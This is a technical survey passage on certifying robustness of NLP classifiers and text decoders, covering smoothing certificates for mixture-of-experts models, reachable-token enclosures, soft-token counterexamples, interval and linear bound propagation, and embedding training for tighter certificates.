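Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertMoE*, tested whether smoothing certificates are valid for mixture-of-experts models. In each layer of these models, a router sends every token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. The researchers certified 100 SST-2 sentences with plain masking, then attacked the smoothed classifier within the certified radius. About a third of the certificates were false.

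| Model | Certified by masking | False | Certified by CertMoE | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 94 | 33.0% | 64 | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 89 | 39.3% | 44 | 9.1% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE-Instruct | 94 | 36.2% | 38 | 0% |

Wang, Gao and colleagues attribute the failures to routing, because an altered word can activate different experts, so in effect a different network runs. CertMoE first certifies that the chosen experts stay within a larger pool, such as 12 of the 60 in each layer of the Qwen model, and then certifies the vote of the model restricted to that pool. Each stage uses 100 copies for the prediction and 500 for the bounds. The overall confidence is 90%, and the running time roughly doubles.

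The improvement is real, but the explanation is doubtful, because smoothing requires only a function from texts to labels, not a fixed network, and the router is part of that function. The low masking rate is a simpler explanation. The experiments masked only 20% of the words, so a single altered word was visible in about 80% of the copies, and the counting argument could not have certified any change. The certificates must therefore have come from low estimates of β. CertMoE used the same masking rate, so its certificates have the same weakness, even though attacks break fewer of them. A test on ordinary language models would help separate the two explanations, but Wang, Gao and colleagues tested only mixture-of-experts models. CertMoE seems useful for identifying fragile inputs, but its gain varies. When combined with SelfDenoise on AG News, it lowered the share of false certificates for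 the Qwen model only from 17.9% to 17.3%.

### The fixed-prefix problem

Wang, Gao and colleagues suggest that one could certify generated text by treating each new token as a classification. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* explains why this is not enough. In its method, separately trained models vote on each token, and the winner's lead shows how many training examples could be altered without changing that token. But the models vote after a particular prefix, meaning the tokens already written, so the lead applies only to that prefix.

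Suppose the second token of a text withstands three altered examples and the fourth withstands 200 (invented numbers). An attacker who alters ten examples may change the second token. The models then vote on the fourth token after a different prefix. Those votes have not been counted, so the figure of 200 no longer applies.

One remedy is to certify the positions in order and use the smallest number for the whole text. With at most three altered examples, the first token cannot change. The second position therefore has the same prefix as before, so its token cannot change either, and the same reasoning applies to every later token. However, all models must vote on each token before any of them can continue. In a test on choosing software tools for a user's request, 500 models took 150 seconds on one GPU, while a single model took 0.3 seconds. Running the models in parallel would remove most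 of the delay. For the median request, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 of the 50,000 training examples to force a different valid tool call.

Certificates that no token changes cover far fewer tokens in open-ended text. With 20 copies of the language model OLMo-1B, they covered an average of 6.1 tokens at the start of a response against one altered example and 0.5 tokens against nine. Instead of voting on each token, the ensemble can vote on whole phrases that each model writes on its own. This avoids the wait after every token, but the votes split more among slightly different wordings as the phrases get longer.

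A latent region creates the same problem without any attack on the training data. If a verifier certifies the fifth token of "They made the best films." with "best" in fourth place, the result does not cover a z for which the decoder emits "worst" there. Proving that no token changes anywhere in the region would avoid the problem, but the certificate would then cover only one text. A certificate for many paraphrases has to account for every prefix that can occur. With two possible tokens at each of 20 positions, there can be just over a million texts. The mixed-integer program handles all of their prefixes correctly, because the indicators at each position determine the next input, but the solver may have to search through a large share of them.

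## Does the certified region contain every emitted text?

An exact integer program covers every text that a decoder can emit, but solving it may take too long. Soft tokens take little computation to analyse, but a certificate for them may cover none of the emitted texts. A region that is easier to analyse is sufficient if and only if it contains every text the decoder can emit.

### Why inclusion is enough

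Let T be the set of all embeddings E(g(z)) for z in the latent region Z. If the decoder has a maximum length, T is finite, because a finite vocabulary allows only finitely many texts. Suppose a verifier has proved a positive margin on a region R, and R contains T. Then

min { m(t) : t ∈ T } ≥ min { m(v) : v ∈ R } > 0,

since every margin that occurs in T also occurs in R. Huang and colleagues rely on this step for typos and synonyms. It uses no property of the classifier, the decoder or the shape of R.

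If an emitted text t lies outside R, the certificate alone settles nothing about it. Let d be the distance from t to R, which is positive if R includes its own boundary. A classifier could have the margin

m(v) = d/2 − dist(v, R),

which equals d/2 everywhere in R and −d/2 at t. This function is continuous and never changes faster than its input moves, so even a very smooth classifier can be right throughout R and wrong at t. Any conclusion about t needs further facts about the particular classifier. This converse is an original argument, and so is the counterexample that follows.

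### A soft certificate for texts that are all wrong

Take a decoder that emits a single token, either a or b, with the one-dimensional embeddings E(a) = −1 and E(b) = 1. Over the latent region, the probability of b ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. The soft token is

u = p(b) · 1 + p(a) · (−1) = 2p(b) − 1,

so all soft outputs lie between −0.2 and 0.2. Let the classifier's margin be 0.5 − |u|. A small ReLU network can compute this exactly, because |u| = ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u).

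| p(b) | Soft token | Margin of soft token | Emitted token | Margin of emitted token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 | a | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | a or b (tie) | −0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | b | −0.5 |

A verifier can prove a margin of at least 0.3 for every soft output even though the classifier gets every emitted text wrong. The proof and its bounds are correct, but they cover only the certified region [−0.2, 0.2], and the emitted texts lie outside it, at −1 and 1.

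Nobody would deploy this classifier, because it is wrong on its entire vocabulary, but the same failure occurs with the linear margin 0.5 − u. This margin is also at least 0.3 on all soft outputs. It is 1.5 at a, which the classifier now labels correctly, but −0.5 at b, which it still mislabels.

Lowering the temperature to 0.1 widens the range of soft outputs to −0.966 through 0.966. The verifier would then find negative margins for both classifiers and correctly reject them. However, a classifier with the margin 0.98 − |u| would still pass, with a lowest soft margin of 0.014, although its margin at both tokens is −0.02. At any positive temperature, the soft outputs never reach −1 or 1, so there is always some classifier that passes but is wrong on both tokens.

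*Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* (2026), a paper on image generation, uses the same mathematics to search for the best sequence of image tokens. The minimum of its relaxed objective need not lie at a single token, so the final argmax is a rounding step. The paper also proves that if the scores can take any value, temperature does not change which weights are possible, because larger scores can compensate for a higher temperature. In the example above, temperature matters only because the latent region limits the scores.

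The earlier counterexample shows that good behaviour on the vectors between tokens does not imply good behaviour on the tokens themselves. The reverse inference also fails. Wang and colleagues attacked a translation model by changing selected input tokens, and often failed to make the output much longer. When they allowed arbitrary vectors in place of the token embeddings, the attack always succeeded, with outputs of more than 500 tokens.

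### Bridging the gap by distance

The tokens in the counterexample lie far from the certified soft outputs, so a natural fix is to require them to be close. By the earlier bound, the distance between them is at most (1 − p_max)·D, where p_max is the highest token probability and D is the largest distance between any two embeddings.

To turn this distance into a change in margin, the verifier needs a Lipschitz constant: a number Λ such that the margin never changes by more than Λ times the distance moved. For a text of n positions with top probabilities p_1, …, p_n, replacing every soft token by the emitted one changes the margin by at most

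Λ · D · √( (1 − p_1)² + … + (1 − p_n)² ).

If the margin is at least c on all soft sequences and c exceeds this bound throughout Z, the classifier labels every emitted text correctly. In effect, the margin extends the certified region by c/Λ in every direction, and the emitted texts lie inside the extended region by the bound on p_max. The argument requires a parallel decoder, because the soft and emitted texts must come from the same scores.

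*Lipschitz Thinking* gives a way to obtain Λ. If the vector of label scores has Lipschitz constant L in Euclidean distance, then the margin has constant √2·L. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid L with little computation, but the result is usually far too large, which makes the required c large too. The method does not cover attention layers, so for a transformer the verifier would have to compute a separate constant that holds on the convex hull of the embeddings.

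The method works correctly on the counterexample, where Λ is 1 and D is 2. At p(b) = 0.6, the bound is 0.4 · 2 = 0.8. Subtracting this from the soft margin of 0.3 gives −0.5, which equals the margin of the emitted token.

For a text of 20 positions with Λ = 1 and D = 4, the margin can change by at most 0.18 if every top probability is at least 0.99. If one position's top probability drops to 0.5, the bound rises to 2.01, and that position accounts for nearly all of the required margin.

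### How low the temperature must be

Lowering the temperature raises p_max without changing which token wins, so it seems to offer a way to make the distance as small as one likes. The question is how low it has to go. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, bound a softmax output from below using upper bounds on the differences between scores. Suppose the winning token leads every other token by at least Δ, and the vocabulary has V tokens. With all scores divided by the temperature τ, their formula becomes

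p_max ≥ 1 / ( 1 + (V − 1) · exp(−Δ/τ) ).

The worst case, in which the bound is exact, has all other tokens sitting precisely Δ behind the winner. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the guaranteed p_max is:

| Lead Δ | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.31 | 0.9999 | > 0.9999 |
| 0.5 | 0.00003 | 0.003 | 0.31 | > 0.9999 |
| 0.1 | 0.00002 | 0.00005 | 0.00015 | 0.31 |
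| 0 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |

With a lead of 1 and a temperature of 0.1, the winning token's guaranteed weight is less than a third, because the small weights of the other 49,999 tokens add up. Halving the temperature to 0.05 raises the guarantee to 0.9999. To guarantee 0.99 with this vocabulary, the temperature must be at most Δ/15.4, which is 0.065 for a lead of 1.

Real decoders usually do better than this worst case because only a few tokens score near the winner. The formula of Wei and colleagues accepts a separate difference for each token, so a verifier can take advantage of this. But it can do little about small leads, which are common. In *Vega-Fafnir*, 10.9% of the positions in greedily decoded text had a lead of 0.375 or less. If positions were independent, about nine in ten 20-token texts would contain at least one such position. These measurements come from fixed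 prompts, whereas a certificate depends on the smallest lead anywhere in the latent region.

### Ties at every temperature

The smallest gap between the top two token scores over the region Z is zero whenever points in Z decode to different tokens at some position. For each token v, let A_v be the part of Z where v has the highest score at that position, ties included. The scores vary continuously, so each A_v contains its own boundary, and together these parts cover Z. A ball or a line segment is connected, so it cannot be split into several such parts that share no points. Two of the parts therefore share a point, and at that point two tokens tie for the highest score.

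Dividing two equal scores by the temperature τ leaves them equal. When the top two scores tie, p_max is therefore at most one half at every temperature, so the bound (1 − p_max)·D is at least D/2.

This is consistent with *Differentiable Scheduled Sampling for Credit Assignment* (2017), which feeds soft tokens back into a decoder during training and notes that they approach the winning token's embedding as the softmax sharpens. That limit holds for any fixed input with a single winner, but inputs closer to a tie need a sharper softmax to get equally close, so no single temperature works for all inputs. When two tokens tie exactly, the soft token approaches the midpoint between their embeddings.

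A better estimate of the distance would not remove the problem either, because by the triangle inequality the soft token is always at least half the distance between the two tied embeddings away from one of them. In the earlier two-word example, "best" (2, 1) and "better" (1, 2) are 1.41 apart, so the soft margin at their tie must exceed 0.71·Λ. A tie between "best" and "worst" (−2, 1) requires more than 2·Λ. A classifier with a small Lipschitz constant might meet the requirement for "best" and "better", so the distance method could still work where the decoder switches only between close synonyms.

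Its use is still narrow, because in a region without ties a parallel decoder emits only one text. Running the classifier on that text once is enough to check it, so soft tokens are unnecessary.

### Listing the reachable tokens

The other repair is to build the region around the tokens themselves instead of using soft tokens. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) began verifying image classifiers by discarding every label that could not have the highest score. The same rule works for a decoder's tokens, although the paper did not apply it to text.

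Suppose the verifier has computed a lower bound ℓ_v and an upper bound u_v on the score of each token v over the whole latent region. The reachable tokens at that position are

K = { v : u_v ≥ the largest ℓ_w of any token w }.

Take three tokens with these score ranges:

- a: [0.1, 0.5]
- b: [0.3, 0.6]
- c: [−1, 0.2]

The largest lower bound is 0.3, from b. Token c scores at most 0.2, always below b, so the verifier drops it. Token a can reach 0.5, so it stays. The certified region is then the line segment between E(a) and E(b).

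The comparison has to keep tokens whose highest possible score equals the cutoff. If c could reach exactly 0.3, it might tie with b, and the decoder's tie-breaking rule might pick c. When Tjeng and colleagues need only the value of the highest score, they also drop candidates that equal the cutoff, because dropping them does not change that value. A verifier that needs to know which token the decoder emits has to keep them.

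For a greedy parallel decoder, the full method has four steps:

1. Bound the score of every token at every position over Z.
2. At each position i, keep the set K_i of reachable tokens.
3. Let R contain every sequence of vectors whose i-th vector lies in the convex hull of the embeddings of K_i.
4. Prove that the margin is positive on R.

To see that R contains every emitted text, take any z in Z and let w be the token that the decoder emits at position i. Its score s_w(z) is at least as high as the score s_x(z) of any other token x, so

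u_w ≥ s_w(z) ≥ s_x(z) ≥ ℓ_x.

This holds for every x, so w is in K_i and step 3 uses its embedding to build the hull. The argument applies to all positions at once, because a parallel decoder's scores depend on z and not on the tokens chosen at other positions. The transfer condition therefore holds, whatever the classifier outputs at points between the embeddings.

Step 4 is the same problem as certifying word substitutions, with the sets K_i in place of the synonym lists. Interval bound propagation can start from the box around each set.

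In the counterexample, the method keeps both tokens and tests the whole interval from −1 to 1. The margin falls to −0.5 within that interval, so the verifier issues no certificate.

The regions of soft outputs and reachable tokens can each contain points that the other lacks. A soft token includes a small weight even on c, so it can lie off the segment between E(a) and E(b). The classifier never receives such a point, so a certificate for the reachable tokens need not cover it.

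### How many tokens remain

The rule is useful only if the score bounds are tight enough to eliminate most of the vocabulary. The best available comparison is with image labels. Tjeng and colleagues could eliminate on average 5.84, 4.57 and 2.67 of the ten labels for digit classifiers trained to withstand pixel changes of up to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, respectively. Fewer candidates are eliminated as the region grows, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, thousands could remain.

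Tighter bounds help, and the verifier doesn't have to compute them for every token. Tjeng and colleagues start with interval arithmetic and use slower linear programs only where a better bound could still make a difference. For one digit network, using the slower method from the start raised the average time per image from 3.5 to 7.8 seconds.

A verifier can also bound the difference between two tokens' scores instead of comparing their separate ranges. In the earlier example with "best", "better" and "worst", the score ranges alone could not exclude "worst", but a bound on the difference between the scores of "better" and "worst" can.

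Decision theorists use both rules to choose between options with uncertain payoffs. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) calls the comparison of ranges interval dominance and the comparison of differences maximality. According to *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), maximality eliminates every option that interval dominance does, but it needs n² − n lower bounds for n options, while interval dominance needs only 2n bounds. For 50,000 tokens, that is about 2.5 billion bounds instead of 100,000. The review suggests applying interval dominance first. If 40 tokens remain, maximality needs only 1,560 more bounds.

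Even the pairwise rule can keep a token that the decoder never emits. Suppose z ranges from −1 to 1 and three tokens have the scores z, −z and −0.1. At least one of the first two scores is always zero or higher, so the decoder never emits the third token. But neither of the first two scores is higher than −0.1 for every z, so testing one pair at a time cannot remove the third token, although the exact integer program can.

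All these rules assume that the deployed decoder computes the scores exactly. If rounding can move each score by up to η, the gap between two scores can shrink by up to 2η, the same margin that Kasa and colleagues require for stable labels. The verifier should then drop v only if u_v + 2η is still below the largest lower bound. In the example, the verifier can still eliminate c when η is 0.04, but not when it is 0.05.

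A measured value of η cannot replace a proven one, because rounding noise on new prompts can exceed it. *Vega-Fafnir* estimated how far rounding could raise a rival token's score relative to the winner's at 5,253 positions. It found that 99% of the values were at most 0.375 and the largest was 1.375. On new prompts, the noise exceeded 0.375 at 99 of 17,178 positions. Computing with more digits reduces the problem considerably. In a test in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), more than 90% of greedy outputs diverged across hardware and batch settings with a 16-bit format, but only 2.2% did with a 32-bit format.

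### Relaxing the yes-or-no variables

Relaxing the exact encoding of greedy decoding gives another region that contains every emitted text. The relaxation allows each token indicator δ_v to take any value between 0 and 1, instead of only 0 or 1, and keeps all other constraints. Every solution of the exact program also satisfies the relaxed constraints, so the region still contains the emitted embeddings. Tjeng and colleagues use this reasoning to bound the units of a network. The bound from the relaxed program is always valid, though it may be loose. For ReLU networks, the relaxed program is a linear program, which a solver can handle much faster than the exact one.

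The relaxed program, like a soft decoder, gives the classifier a weighted average of token embeddings. For each z, a soft decoder produces one average, with weights fixed by the softmax. The relaxed program allows every average that satisfies its constraints, including the one that puts all the weight on the emitted token, so only the relaxed program preserves the guarantee for emitted text. In the counterexample, the soft token at the tie is the single point 0, while the relaxed program allows the whole segment from −1 to 1.

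The relaxation does not replace the reachable-token rule. Recall the constraint that links the highest score o_max to the indicator of a token v, where U is the largest upper bound of any score:

o_max ≤ o_v + (U − ℓ_v)(1 − δ_v).

For token c in the last example, U − ℓ_c = 0.6 + 1 = 1.6. The highest score is at least 0.3 and c reaches at most 0.2, so the constraint permits any δ_c up to 1 − 0.1/1.6, or about 0.94. Unless c is dropped beforehand, the relaxed program therefore allows an average that consists almost entirely of c, which the decoder can never emit.

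However, the relaxed constraints preserve some of the token's dependence on z, which the convex hull loses. At a z where b scores 0.6 and a scores 0.1, the constraint forces δ_a to be zero, so the program allows only b near that z. The hull of {a, b} permits any mixture at any z. The relaxed constraints help most when several positions depend on the same z, because the program then rules out some combinations of tokens that never occur together. A verifier can use both methods, first eliminating unreachable tokens and then relaxing the indicators of the rest.

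Better constraints can tighten the relaxation further. In *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) construct such constraints for the maximum of several affine functions. The highest token score is such a maximum, because each score is an affine function of the decoder's last hidden layer. Anderson and colleagues report substantially shorter solving times for image classifiers, but have not tested the method on vocabularies.

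### When the decoder samples

So far we have assumed greedy decoding. Plain sampling can emit any token in the vocabulary, and lowering the temperature makes rare tokens less likely but still possible. As *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) points out, a sampled decoder will eventually choose alternatives that greedy decoding never selects.

Truncated sampling limits the set of tokens a decoder can emit. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes top-k sampling, which keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities and draws one, and decoding under a grammar, which excludes tokens that would make the text invalid. To extend the reachable-token rule to top-k sampling, the verifier keeps v unless at least k other tokens have lower bounds above u_v. If that many do, they all outscore v at every z, so v is never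 among the top k. With k = 1, this is the greedy rule. With k = 2, the verifier also keeps c in the three-token example, because only b is certain to outscore it.

For samplers, a guarantee about probability may be more useful than one about every possible text. *BEAVER* (2025) computes such a guarantee for a language model and a single prompt. It builds a tree of prefixes, and each run of the model extends one prefix by every token. From the finished branches it derives a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the response has a required property, and the interval between them only narrows. At each length, fewer than 1/ε prefixes can have a probability above ε. With at most 20 tokens and ε = 0.001, that leaves fewer than 20,000 such prefixes to extend.

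Requiring a classifier to give the correct label would yield a guarantee for one hidden vector z. For a whole latent region Z, a verifier would also have to bound the token probabilities over Z. The softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues could be a starting point, but using them this way is only a suggestion.

### When tokens feed back

The fixed-prefix problem recurs when a decoder takes its own tokens as input, but the reachable-token method can cover all prefixes together. The verifier feeds the convex hull of K_4 into the decoder and computes score bounds at position five that hold for every vector in the hull.

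The proof is by induction. If the hulls contain the emitted tokens up to position four, the new bounds contain the scores the decoder computes next. The emitted token at position five is then in K_5, and the same step applies to every later position.

A soft decoder lacks this property because it feeds back only one average. *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* points out, for its image model, that a network's output for an average embedding is not the average of its outputs for the individual tokens. The hull avoids this error because it includes the individual tokens. But the decoder's bounds must then also hold for mixtures, such as half "best" and half "worst". Covering these mixtures can widen the score ranges, which can let more tokens into the next set and widen the ranges again.

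A verifier can limit this by treating different tokens as separate cases. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) did the same with turn commands for a system that steers a drone away from other aircraft. Every second, the system computes five scores and selects one of five turn commands, and that command determines which network runs next. The verifier pairs each possible command with a box of aircraft positions. From each pair, it follows every command that the score bounds cannot rule out.

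The number of pairs could grow fivefold at each step. When there are more than five, the verifier repeatedly merges the two closest boxes that share a command until five are left. It never merges boxes with different commands, so it never averages two discrete choices. After about 12 days of computation, Clavière and colleagues proved that the system avoids a collision for 20 steps from 90.3% of the starting positions.

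For a recurrent decoder with a fixed-size memory, the equivalent would be to pair each reachable token with a box of memory vectors. The number of pairs would never exceed the vocabulary size, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is far larger than a set of five commands. A transformer reads its entire prefix, so merging two prefixes would also require boxes around all earlier positions.

In one easy case, the whole region emits a single text. Kasa and colleagues prove that two runs of a greedy decoder produce the same text if, at every step, the top token's lead is more than twice the largest difference between the two runs' scores. They had changes in hardware and batching in mind, but their induction also works for any two points of a latent region that meet this condition. The prefixes agree up to each step, so the scores are comparable and the same token scores highest at both points.

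### When the length varies

The end marker is a token, so the same bounds determine where a text can end. If the marker is not in K_6, no text ends at position six. If it is the only token in K_8, every text has ended by position eight. Where the marker and other tokens are both reachable, a text may end or continue.

Each possible text length needs its own region and proof, so if texts can end at position six, seven or eight, all three proofs must succeed. When a parallel decoder predicts the text's length first, the reachable-token rule also applies to that prediction. If the bounds never force an ordinary decoder to stop, the verifier must continue up to the program's maximum length.

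## How much precision the enclosure costs

A region can contain every text that the decoder emits and still be too large to certify. The earlier counterexample has two tokens, with embeddings −1 and 1. If the sign of its margin is reversed, the margin becomes |u| − 0.5, and the classifier labels both tokens correctly with a margin of 0.5. The convex hull of the two embeddings is the interval from −1 to 1, and the margin at its midpoint is −0.5. No sound verifier, even a complete one, can therefore certify this interval, although every emitted text is safe.

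A verifier of soft tokens would also reject the classifier, because the soft outputs in that example lay between −0.2 and 0.2, where the new margin is at most −0.3.

Checking the two tokens one at a time solves the problem but requires two proofs instead of one. In a longer text, the number of proofs doubles with each two-token position the verifier splits, so it could split only some of them. If one position can hold "best" or "worst" and all the others switch only between close synonyms, splitting that one position might be enough.

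### The hull, the box and the layers

An interval verifier in effect enlarges the set of inputs twice before the network computes anything, first from the listed vectors to their convex hull and then from the hull to the smallest box around it. Each layer then loosens the bounds further. The example above shows only the effect of taking the hull, because in one dimension the hull and the box are the same interval.

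The box can lose precision even when the convex hull loses none. Suppose "best" is at (2, 1), "better" is at (1, 2), and the margin is a_1 + a_2 − 2.5. The coordinates sum to 3 at both words and everywhere on the line between them, so the margin is 0.5 on the whole hull. The box also contains the corner (1, 1), where the margin is −0.5.

In the earlier two-word network, all the lost precision came from passing intervals through the layers. The lowest margin over the whole box is still 2, at "better movies" itself, but interval bound propagation (IBP) gives a lower bound of only 1.

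Using the convex hull loses no precision if the margin is an affine function, because such a function reaches its minimum at a corner of the hull, and every corner is a listed vector. Many verifiers exploit this with linear bound propagation. They enclose each nonlinear unit between two linear functions, combine these into one linear function of the input that never exceeds the margin, and minimize that function over the region. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, point out that this minimization gives the same result on a set and on its convex hull.

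Using the hull still reduces precision at an earlier step, when the verifier chooses the linear functions. A line that never exceeds |u| on the interval from −1 to 1 is at most 0 at the midpoint, so it is also at most 0 at one of the two tokens. If the line only had to satisfy this bound at the two tokens, it could have the constant value 1, which would certify both.

### At most t changes

The shape of the region matters a great deal when an attacker may change only a few words. The box lets every word change at once. The simplex of Huang and colleagues limits the number of changes but multiplies the size of each one by that limit. They considered the exact hull infeasible for more than one substitution because the number of variants grows exponentially.

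Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen found a short description of it, for images in which an attacker may change at most t pixels. Let f_i be the change at pixel i as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction. Their theorem states that the convex hull consists of exactly the images with

f_i ≤ 1 for every i, and f_1 + … + f_k ≤ t.

The box keeps only the limit on each pixel. Keeping only the limit on the sum instead gives a stretched polytope, which lets one pixel move t times as far as it really can, much like the simplex for text.

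The three regions give simple bounds for an affine function. Suppose changes at four positions can lower a margin by at most 5, 2, 1 and 1, respectively, and the attacker may change two positions.

| Region | Rule | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hull | sum of the t largest effects | 5 + 2 = 7 |
| Box | sum of all effects | 5 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 9 |
| Scaled simplex | t times the largest effect | 2 · 5 = 10 |

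If the original margin is 8, only the exact hull gives a certificate. Either the simplex or the box can be tighter, depending on the effects. With four equal effects of 3, the simplex gives a bound of 6, which is exact, and the box gives 12.

Volume is a poor guide to which region to use. By the volume formulas of Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, with 20 pixels and t = 2, the stretched polytope is only about 0.002% larger than the exact hull, while the box is about 2.3 trillion times larger. Yet adding sixteen positions with no effect to the table would leave the three bounds at 7, 9 and 10. The polytope's tiny extra volume lies in long spikes at the corners, where a linear function takes its extreme values. In Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's experiments, certification succeeded more often with the box than with the polytope once t exceeded 4.

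The exact rule takes about as long to compute as the box rule. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen built it into CoVerD, a complete verifier that covers all choices of t pixels with larger groups, tries to prove each group safe, and splits the groups where this fails. Tighter bounds let CoVerD use fewer, larger groups. This made it 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks, with a geometric mean of 3.16.

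All of these experiments are on images. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen note that word replacement has the same form when each word has its own fixed vector, and a box around each word's replacements takes the place of a pixel's range. That version would still lose precision at each position because the box includes points outside the hull of the replacements. A verifier could avoid this loss in an affine first layer by computing the effect of every listed word, keeping the largest effect at each position, and adding up the t largest of these.

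### What the layers add

Even with the exact convex hull, linear bound propagation often fails to certify robust inputs. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested this for single-pixel changes, without CoVerD's splitting, and compared the results with those of a complete verifier. The bounds certified 94 of 97 robust images for a fully connected digit classifier, but none of 94 for the largest convolutional digit classifier and none of 61 for a classifier of CIFAR-10 colour photos. No smaller convex region contains all the changed images, so the loss must come from how the bounds pass through the network.

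According to *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), this loss has several sources. A box around a layer's inputs drops the correlations between them, a loose bound in an early layer loosens all later ones, and every ReLU whose input can have either sign adds a little more loss. Considering several units of a layer together helps, but *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that no method that relaxes one layer at a time is exact for every ReLU network, however many units it treats jointly, and that the error can be arbitrarily large.

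Linear bound propagation has an advantage over intervals because it cancels linear terms correctly, returning 0 for x − x, but it can't do the same for curved terms. For x² − x² with x between −1 and 1, the best straight line above x² is the constant 1 and the best line above −x² is the constant 0, so the upper bound is 1, although the true value is always 0. Ataei (2026) proves a general version of this in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*. On the curved parts of a network, any method that bounds one operation at a time gives the sum of the separate maxima, while the true value is the maximum of all the operations taken together.

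In recurrent networks, such losses can compound. Xie and Alanwar distinguish the looseness that arises within one step from the looseness that accumulates across steps, and give an example with two memory units. At each step, the network rotates its memory by 45 degrees, shrinks it to 85% of its length and adds an input of size at most ε. The memory's length never exceeds about 4.7ε. But a rotated box needs a larger upright box to enclose it, and this enlargement outweighs the shrinking, so the interval radius grows by about a fifth per step and reaches roughly 22,700ε after 50 steps.

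This doesn't happen in every recurrent design. Mamba multiplies each memory unit by a number between 0 and 1 and never rotates the memory, so Xie and Alanwar could prove that the recurrence adds no looseness beyond what arises within each step. They also constructed an LSTM whose true memory settles down while its intervals stay at least 0.94 wide, however small the input changes. In the gated networks they trained, the intervals reached their full width after a few dozen tokens. This supports Jia and colleagues' suspicion that long chains of calculation made the LSTM's certificates weaker.

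### Moving the word vectors

The precision lost by using a box instead of the hull depends on the coordinates, which a designer can change. Suppose the coordinates are a_1 + a_2 and a_1 − a_2 instead of a_1 and a_2. Then "best" moves from (2, 1) to (3, 1) and "better" from (1, 2) to (3, −1). The smallest box around the new points is the line segment between them, and the margin a_1 + a_2 − 2.5 is the first coordinate minus 2.5. IBP therefore gives a lower bound of 0.5 on the margin, which is its exact minimum.

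Jia and colleagues let training find such a transformation. Their networks first pass each pre-trained word vector through a learned layer,

φ(w) = ReLU(g(φ_pre(w))),

where g is affine, and only then draw the box around the results. This is possible because the layer handles each word separately, so the verifier can still run it on every listed word. Certified training then adjusts g until the allowed words fit tightly into a box.

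The layer was essential. Without it, the best convolutional network Jia and colleagues could train certified 52.2% of the development reviews, whereas the full method certified 74.2% of the test reviews. Results were no better when they kept the layer but drew the box before it. The gain therefore depends on transforming the individual words before enclosing them, not on the number of parameters.

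Huang and colleagues tested a simpler change, replacing the classifier's ordinary word vectors with counter-fitted ones, in which synonyms lie closer together. For a normally trained network and one substitution, this increased the number of sentences that IBP could verify by up to 33.2%. Accuracy on the original sentences fell slightly, but accuracy under attack and under exhaustive checking rose, so the counter-fitted vectors made the classifier more robust as well as easier to verify.

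Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, made the size of the box a training target. For a word x with synonyms x′, they minimize

Σ_j max { |φ(x)_j − φ(x′)_j| : x′ a synonym of x } − (average of min(d(x, x̃), α)) + α.

For each coordinate j, the first term takes the largest distance from x to any of its synonyms, then adds these distances up. The average, taken over randomly chosen other words x̃, pushes these words away from x until their distance d from it reaches α. Without this push, chains of synonyms would pull unrelated words together, the same problem that ruled out giving all interchangeable words one vector.

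Combined with IBP training, the new vectors raised the certified share of reviews from 76.73% to 84.78% on IMDB, from 88.72% to 93.66% on Yelp, and from 69.15% to 76.95% on SST-2. Without IBP training, a network that used the new vectors certified 72.37% of the IMDB reviews after one ordinary pass through the training data, while the normally trained convolutional network of Jia and colleagues had certified 0.1%. Much of the looseness in small networks thus seems to come from the input region. However, further ordinary training lowers the certified share again, so Wang, Yang and colleagues stopped after one pass.

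Other training methods act on the network instead of the vectors. Bouri and colleagues bound the effect of a substitution by the sum of a linear term and a quadratic term, and train the network to keep both small. The quadratic term accounts for changes in the network's sensitivity. They report certified accuracy up to 23.4% higher than that of earlier methods.

All these remedies assume that the words sharing a box mean roughly the same thing, which may not be true of the tokens a decoder can reach. If the score bounds allow both "best" and "worst" at one position, moving their vectors together would shrink the box but also remove the difference that a sentiment classifier needs. For decoders, splitting such a position looks more promising than retraining the vectors.

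### Transformers

The certificates for whole reviews come from small convolutional and recurrent networks. Transformers are harder to bound because attention multiplies varying units with each other and then applies softmax. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, improved the bounds for the products. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, then xy is at most x and also at most y. An established verifier always uses the same one of these two planes. Liu and colleagues use the mixture

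xy ≤ (1 − α)x + αy,

which is valid for every α between 0 and 1, and search for the values of α that give the highest lower bound on the margin. Stopping the search early never makes the result unsound.

The tests covered sentiment classifiers with one, two, three and six layers and 512 numbers per token, as well as TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT with four layers and 312 numbers per token. In each of 1,400 tasks, the vector of one word could move within a ball, and the verifier searched for the largest radius at which it could still prove that the label would not change. The radius limits the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates.

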